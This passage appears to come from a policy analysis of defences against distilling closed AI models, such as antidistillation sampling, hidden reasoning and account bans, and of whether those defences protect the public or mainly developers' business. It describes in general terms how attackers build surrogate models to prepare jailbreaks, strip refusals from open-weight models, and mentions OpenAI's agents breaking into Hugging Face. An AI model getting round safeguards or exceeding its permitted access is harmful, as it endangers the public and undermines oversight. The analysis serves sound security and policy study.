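A provider could also let copiers collect text that is poor training data for a student model. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) does this by adjusting the probability of each next token as the provider's model writes its reasoning. This is meant to make the text much less useful for distillation while preserving the model's performance. The provider doesn't know which student the copier will train, so the method uses a smaller model to estimate which outputs would help a student most.

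Researchers usually test such defences on a student that gives every example equal weight. A real copier would look at the data first and favour the useful examples. Allouah and colleagues therefore treat distillation as a game between the provider and an adaptive student. Let *v* be the value of an output as training data, *π*<sub>ref</sub> the model's normal probability of producing it, *π*<sub>rel</sub> its probability after the provider's alterations, and *π*<sub>eff</sub> its share of the student's training mixture. The provider can't change the outputs too much without ruining them for customers, and the student can only choose among the outputs it receives. Within those limits, each side's best response to the other is

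*π*<sub>rel</sub> ∝ *π*<sub>ref</sub> *e*<sup>−*λv*</sup> and *π*<sub>eff</sub> ∝ *π*<sub>rel</sub> *e*<sup>*ηv*</sup>,

where a larger *λ* means that the provider suppresses useful outputs more strongly, and a larger *η* means that the student favours them more strongly.

Combining the two formulas gives *π*<sub>eff</sub> ∝ *π*<sub>ref</sub> *e*<sup>(*η*−*λ*)*v*</sup>. If *η* equals *λ*, the student's choices cancel the provider's alterations. Suppose a model normally gives a useful answer (*v* = 1) and a worthless one (*v* = 0) equally often. With *λ* = 1, the provider cuts the useful answer's share from 50% to 27%, and a student with *η* = 1 restores it to 50% by giving it more weight. Real students will do worse because they have to estimate which examples are useful and end up relying on fewer of them. Even so, weighting examples this way is an effective response that most earlier tests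 left out.

Allouah and colleagues tested adaptive students on two sets of mathematics problems. Against the leading defences, these students scored roughly 50% higher than students that weighted every example equally, a relative gain like a rise from 20% to 30% of problems solved. Some of the spoiled examples were easy to spot, including one that repeated a single word. The students only reweighted data they already had and made no new queries, so a copier with more options could do better.

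The same researchers propose a faster defence, which blends the teacher's next-token probabilities with those of a small model. This makes the teacher less likely to write text to which the small model assigns low probability, which is probably the text a student would learn most from. On one set of problems, the defended model took about 1.6 times as long to generate text as an undefended one, compared with 2.9 times for the leading alternative. The alternative blocked distillation better, but its advantage shrank considerably once students adapted. Allouah and colleagues conclude that strong distillation "remains difficult to stop".

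A later defence alters the style of the reasoning. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) reports that student models trained on the altered text still did poorly after a paraphrasing program had reworded it. The paper calls this program a legacy attack. A copier could instead have a modern language model rewrite all the text from scratch, which is a much harder test of the defence.

The leading providers already hide the full reasoning that these methods alter. Copiers can still collect the answers and summaries that customers pay for, so providers would have to alter those to make them less useful for copying. In February, Anthropic said it was developing safeguards that would make Claude's outputs less useful for illicit distillation without making the service worse for legitimate customers.

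### Which attackers the measures affect

The table compares the measures' likely effects on copying a model's abilities and on three ways of preparing a jailbreak. Most entries are inferences from how the measures work, because the companies' tests cover only the extraction of reasoning.

| Measure | Capability copying | Building a surrogate | Direct query attacks | Use of ready-made surrogates |
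|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding token probabilities | Makes each query less informative | Makes each query less informative | Removes a signal of partial progress | None |
| Hiding reasoning | Withholds valuable data, though further training can reduce its advantage | Little, if answers are enough | May hide why an attempt failed | None |
| Rate limits and account bans | Raise the cost of large campaigns | Little at small volumes | Limit the number of attempts | None |
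| Classifiers for extraction attempts | Block many requests for reasoning | Little, because ordinary questions pass | Little, because they look for a different kind of request | None |
| Binding hidden reasoning | Prevents its reuse in other conversations | Little, if answers are enough | Little, because customers can still edit a conversation if they give up the reasoning | None |
| Altering outputs | Makes answers worse training data, less so for adaptive students | Unknown, because the tests measured mathematics | Little | None |

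Building a surrogate probably takes far less data than copying a frontier model's abilities, because a surrogate only has to respond to attacks as the target does. Angell and colleagues used answers to harmless requests to make their student models somewhat better at matching the target in this way. Jahan and Sun used 25,000 of one model's answers to change how another model answered medical questions. If a 99% reduction applied to all 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February, 160,000 would remain, more than six times as many as Jahan and Sun used. Anthropic's reduction also concerns reasoning, so a copier who wants only ordinary answers may lose much less. But neither experiment involved a frontier target, and nobody has shown how many answers a good surrogate for one would need.

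To copy a target model's abilities, a company needs examples of every skill it wants, including long, multi-step tasks. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges covered only coding and tool use. According to The Straits Times, distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full abilities.

The last column shows no effects because an attacker with a ready-made surrogate does not copy the target and contacts the closed service only to use the finished attack. The target's safety training and external safeguards can stop that attack, but there is no copying for anti-extraction measures to detect. Anti-extraction measures could affect only surrogates that developers have not yet released, by making future open-weight models less capable or less similar to the target.

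## Does extraction resistance protect the public or mainly the developer's business?

When developers defend extraction resistance on safety grounds, they mostly talk about the danger of the copy. The Frontier Model Forum warns in its brief that a copier can reproduce a model's main abilities without its safety measures. It says a model distilled for coding picks up the skill but little, if any, of the original's safety training. OpenAI gives the example of someone distilling a model's hacking ability and using the copy for attacks the original would have refused to help with. The copier might never send a harmful request, because answers about ordinary programming and defensive security can teach skills that also help an attacker. CyberScoop quotes a similar claim Anthropic made in February, that illicitly distilled models "lack necessary safeguards".

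Attackers could also practise jailbreaks on the copy and then use them on the original. The Forum's brief doesn't mention this harm, and neither does the July post in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's position on open-weight models. NIST does argue that preventing extraction can mitigate later attacks on the original. But the developers' public case for preventing extraction doesn't seem to depend on that argument, so it can still hold even if extracted surrogates turn out to add very little to what attackers can already do.

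### State rivalry and suspicions about motive

CNAS is mainly concerned with competition between states. It argues that copying lets Chinese developers improve their models faster than their limited supply of advanced chips would allow, partly because American servers generate the training data. Once one developer has copied an ability, others can learn it from that developer's model. CNAS also points to military use, citing a Chinese army unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan that has worked with a company on a system that runs on a DeepSeek model.

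In his post for Anthropic, Amodei likewise says his main concern is that authoritarian governments will build more powerful AI than the United States, followed by misuse for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He wants a crackdown on large-scale distillation mainly because it helps China get around limits on chips. His main remedy for misuse is mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also says that which state is behind the copiers matters far more than their release of open weights. This argument has less to do with criminals than the one Anthropic made in February about missing safeguards.

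Critics suspect that the safety case protects Anthropic's market position. The Next Web reports that the investor Bill Gurley finds Anthropic's stance extremely convenient. It adds that Anthropic has a commercial grievance of its own, because White House officials allege that Moonshot built Kimi K3 by distilling Fable, one of Anthropic's models. The article also says that none of this makes the safety case wrong. Another common complaint is that American developers trained their own models on other people's writing without asking. That may be a fair charge of double standards, but it doesn't affect whether a copied model would be dangerous.

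Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique, and Moonshot denies having made Kimi K3 this way. American agencies have backed and extended the accusations. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies and says copying is the core of their AI development. Some of its details are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025 and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until that August. It also lists gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can download, among the models that Moonshot distilled.

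CNAS concedes that nobody can say precisely how much copying has helped. Measuring this would require training the same model with and without the copied answers, and outsiders have neither the data nor the hundreds of millions of dollars needed. Chinese models do best on science and coding tests, which could be because their developers copied those skills or because they chose to work on them. CNAS still thinks the evidence is strong enough to act on. It argues that companies in such a competitive market would not keep paying for copying campaigns that didn't work, and it cites Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, who said Chinese AI companies must end their "reliance on shortcuts". This is reasonable evidence that copying helps, but it doesn't show how many months copying saves.

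### If copying were impossible

Extraction resistance can't prevent anything an attacker could still do if training on a closed model's answers were useless. Three safety claims look quite different when tested this way.

One claim is that extraction resistance denies attackers a surrogate. Even if extraction were impossible, they could still query the target directly or use gpt-oss-120b, whose selected attacks mostly worked on GPT-5. They would lose the extra transfer that Angell and colleagues got by distilling one open model into another, but nobody has measured that gain on a current closed service. They also couldn't copy a private filter or a specialised model with no public relative. For most chat services, then, resistance would deny attackers an improvement of unknown size to a surrogate they already have.

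Developers make a stronger argument, that resistance to extraction keeps attackers from getting a copy of a frontier model's abilities without its safeguards. Without copying, attackers could still download open-weight models and remove their refusals, but those models would probably be weaker or arrive later. Amodei says that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier but not let them catch up. Preventing copies therefore gives the public some part of that delay, and only for dangerous abilities that the closed model's safeguards actually withhold.

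The loss of safeguards matters less to this claim than developers suggest, because the public gets an unsafeguarded model when someone releases the weights, whether or not the safeguards survived the copying. If a company copied a model's refusals along with its abilities and then published the weights, other people could soon remove the refusals. Peter Garraghan, the founder of the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that "every open-weight model has an abliterated version", meaning one with its refusals removed. A copier who kept the weights on its own servers could instead add new filters and close the accounts of people who misused the model.

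The remaining claim is that extraction resistance denies attackers signals they could use in direct attacks. Even if copying a model were impossible, attackers could still use token probabilities and full reasoning to improve failed attempts if the service displayed them. Some anti-extraction measures hide these signals, but that benefit is separate from preventing copying. It is also limited, because Boundary Point Jailbreaking works without the signals.

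Some of these benefits are unrelated to copying. According to Xakep's *В OpenAI заявляют, что прервали кампанию по дистилляции, связанную с Moonshot AI* (2026), the researchers who recovered encrypted reasoning in August warned that the weakness they used could also help with jailbreaks and expose private data. Customers would want providers to fix that weakness even if no rival ever trained on the recovered reasoning.

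### Who could make or use a copy

Extraction resistance most directly affects state-backed laboratories, which have the staff and computing power to turn millions of answers into a competitive model. A laboratory that could no longer copy would still have its own researchers, the chips it can buy or smuggle, and espionage, all of which CNAS lists as parts of China's effort to catch up. It also wouldn't need to publish its models. Amodei thinks the most dangerous model may be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army and security services. The public would never download such a model, so the usual argument about stripped safeguards doesn't apply.

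Few criminal groups could train a copy of a frontier model. They might manage a narrow one, since Jahan and Sun's medical copy cost about $12, but they can more easily buy access to the original. CNAS describes a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. People used it to make deepfake images of others without their consent, and they needed neither a copy nor an open-weight model to do so. Microsoft sued the operators in December 2024. Identity checks and account bans, which providers also use against copiers, would hinder such a group more than hiding the model's reasoning would. But resellers have adapted to bans, and one in China, CloseAI, lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary operating expenses.

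A lone attacker can't train a copy of a frontier model, but can download an open-weight model whose safeguards someone else has already removed. Extraction resistance affects this attacker only if it delays the release of open-weight models or makes them less capable. It doesn't stop the attacker from using weights that are already public.

Criminals and lone attackers therefore depend on what a few companies decide to publish. If Moonshot copied as much as Anthropic says it does, but stopped releasing weights and guarded its own service well, most of the added danger from these attackers would disappear. The military concern and Anthropic's loss of customers would remain.

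### Where the commercial interest fits

Closed developers have a lot of money at stake. Anthropic reached a valuation of $965 billion in May and is preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* describes the companies' worry that imitations will undercut their prices and take their customers. An anonymous source told its reporters that US officials estimate that unauthorised distillation costs billions of dollars in annual profit. The sum is hard to check, but a company that spends heavily to develop a model does have to recover the money while the model is still better than cheaper ones.

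The companies' rules on distillation also reflect commercial interests. The same article explains that developers let customers distil their models for some products that don't compete with their own. A harmless product can break the rules if it competes, whereas the dangers the Forum's brief describes depend on what a copy can do and who can use it. If the rules were only about safety, they would mainly distinguish dangerous abilities from harmless ones.

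Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that a company's source of revenue helps predict its view of open weights. Nvidia sells chips, so it gains from every additional model that people run. CNAS notes that cloud companies sell access to many developers' models and don't depend on any one of them staying ahead. Their platforms offer models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot. The prediction fails for OpenAI and Google, which both earn money from closed models but signed a public letter in July defending open weights.

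Extraction resistance can serve both the provider's business and the public because both can benefit from a delay in copying the model. While the provider stays ahead, it can charge more for its model, and defenders can use the time to prepare. The provider nearly always gains from the delay, but the public is safer only under certain conditions.

| Situation | Effect on the provider's business if copying fails | Effect on public misuse |
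|---|---|---|
| The copier would release a dangerous ability, and the closed model's safeguards hold | Keeps its lead | Delayed until another open-weight model has the ability |
| The same, but attackers can reliably jailbreak the closed model | Keeps its lead | Little change |
| The ability is harmless, such as better translation | Keeps its lead | None |
| The copier would keep its weights private and guard its service well | Keeps its lead | Little change |
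| Open-weight models already have the dangerous ability | May still limit price competition | Little change |

Protecting the provider's lead can also cost the public money. Axios expects open models to make AI more like a commodity and reduce the profits of OpenAI and Anthropic, which would mean lower prices for customers. If extraction resistance slows the development of cheap models, customers lose some of that saving, whether or not the models are dangerous. This cost is easiest to justify for hacking and biology, where a few months of delay might prevent serious harm. It is much harder to justify on safety grounds for customer service or creative writing, which the American agencies list among the skills that Chinese companies copied.

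### Costs to researchers and customers

A provider that hides its model's reasoning from copiers also hides it from people who study the model's safety. A researcher may want to know why the model refused one harmful request and answered another, or whether it detected that it was being tested. With only the answer and a summary of the reasoning, they can't check either point properly and have to rely on the provider's account. Providers could reduce this problem by giving vetted researchers the full reasoning and limiting how much each can collect. A few research teams would need far less data than a company training a rival model.

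Classifiers and account checks can mistake legitimate work for copying. A team testing a model's safety may send thousands of similar prompts in a short time, as someone copying the model would. If the provider blocks the team, the test stops, but the team at least knows it was blocked.

Altered answers would be harder to notice. The NSA, CISA and the FBI advise developers who suspect malicious distillation to "subtly alter responses" so that the copied data is worth less. A legitimate user wrongly suspected of distillation would then get worse answers without being told. If that user were a safety team, it could publish results that don't reflect the answers ordinary customers get. Providers could avoid this by registering research accounts, but small or independent teams may find it hard to get them.

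Rules against copying can also deter lawful distillation. CNAS notes that the Allen Institute for AI used distillation to develop Olmo 3, an open-weight model, and that OpenAI sells tools that let business customers distil its models. The rules also make surrogates harder to study. To measure how much a copy helps in attacking a current closed model, researchers have to make a copy and use it to attack the original, which would probably break the provider's terms of service unless they had permission. The companies that sell the protected models, and researchers they approve, are therefore best placed to measure the benefit of extraction resistance.

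### The American policy record

On 23 April 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sent federal departments a memorandum, NSTM-4, which says that foreign organisations, mainly in China, use coordinated proxy accounts and jailbreaks to extract abilities from American models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. The memorandum commits the government to sharing intelligence with developers and exploring ways to hold the copiers accountable, The Next Web reports. Michael Kratsios, who signed it, also said that copiers cannot reproduce the full abilities of American models, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). In June, the president told the defence secretary and the NSA director in a memo to work with companies to prevent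 the theft and copying of advanced models, Government Executive (2026) reported.

Congress has considered penalties for model extraction. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) would require an assessment of foreign extraction attacks, create a public list of attackers and authorise sanctions against them, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill. The government could also restrict exports to attackers by putting them on the Entity List. The bill's sponsor, Bill Huizenga, gave both economic and security reasons for it in The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. He called extraction a form of economic coercion and intellectual property theft, and said the United States had to stop China from stealing the hacking abilities of models such as Mythos.

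The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0 on 22 April. Neither chamber had passed it by the end of that month, according to The Lobby News' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. If it has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Democrats will then control both chambers, and it is still unclear what they will do about AI.

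Some analysts want the bill to be narrower. The Center for Data Innovation (2026) supports action against large-scale copying but asks for changes to protect legitimate research. A Taiwanese news article by 何 (2026), *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, describes the objection that the bill relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service. These private contracts differ between companies and can change often, so a company could in effect redefine which conduct leads to federal sanctions. The suggested alternative is to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. The article also reports calls for a public summary of the evidence against each listed company and explicit protection for open-source development and safety research. These changes would spare many legitimate users while still covering the campaigns Anthropic described, which used thousands of fraudulent accounts.

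Others want stronger measures. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* calls for further policy on the link between distillation and access to advanced chips. CNAS points out that the Commerce Department does not currently treat the use of a model through a cloud service as a controlled export, so putting a Chinese company on the Entity List might not stop an American provider from answering its requests. CNAS recommends an emergency presidential order that would bar American providers from serving named Chinese developers and place full financial sanctions on the resellers, and on the developers too if they kept copying.

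Open weights became a separate dispute in July, after reports that some officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. A letter published by Microsoft as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) had 25 corporate signatories when Nvidia's chief executive shared it on 24 July, according to Lichtenberg (2026). PPC Land counted 77 signatories three days later, and by 3 August there were more than 270. The signatories accept that nobody can recall released weights, but argue that defenders need models comparable to those that attackers use. They ask lawmakers to address unlawful extraction through targeted rules and leave ordinary distillation alone.

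Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He agreed with the letter that distillation calls for targeted legal and commercial measures, so the two sides were closer on extraction than their public quarrel suggests. They disagreed about who benefits from wide access to strong models. Amodei fears that in biology an attacker could act quickly, while a defence such as a vaccination campaign would take years. The letter's supporters could point to computer security. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, closed models refused to help the company analyse the attack, so it used open-weight models on its own machines. If extraction resistance holds back future open-weight models, it will hold back defenders who rely on them as well as attackers.

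Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, describes a bill from October that would have NIST develop guidance on these attacks. One sponsor gave a commercial reason for the bill, arguing that American companies spend a great deal to stay ahead and that distillation rewards stealing over innovation.

On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a report that recommends penalties for illicit extraction. The report also says the United States has no open-weight model that can compete with China's on price and performance, and recommends building one. Such a model could reduce dependence on China, the report's main concern. But criminals could also download it, remove its refusals and use it to prepare attacks on closed models, even if its developer had never copied another company's model.
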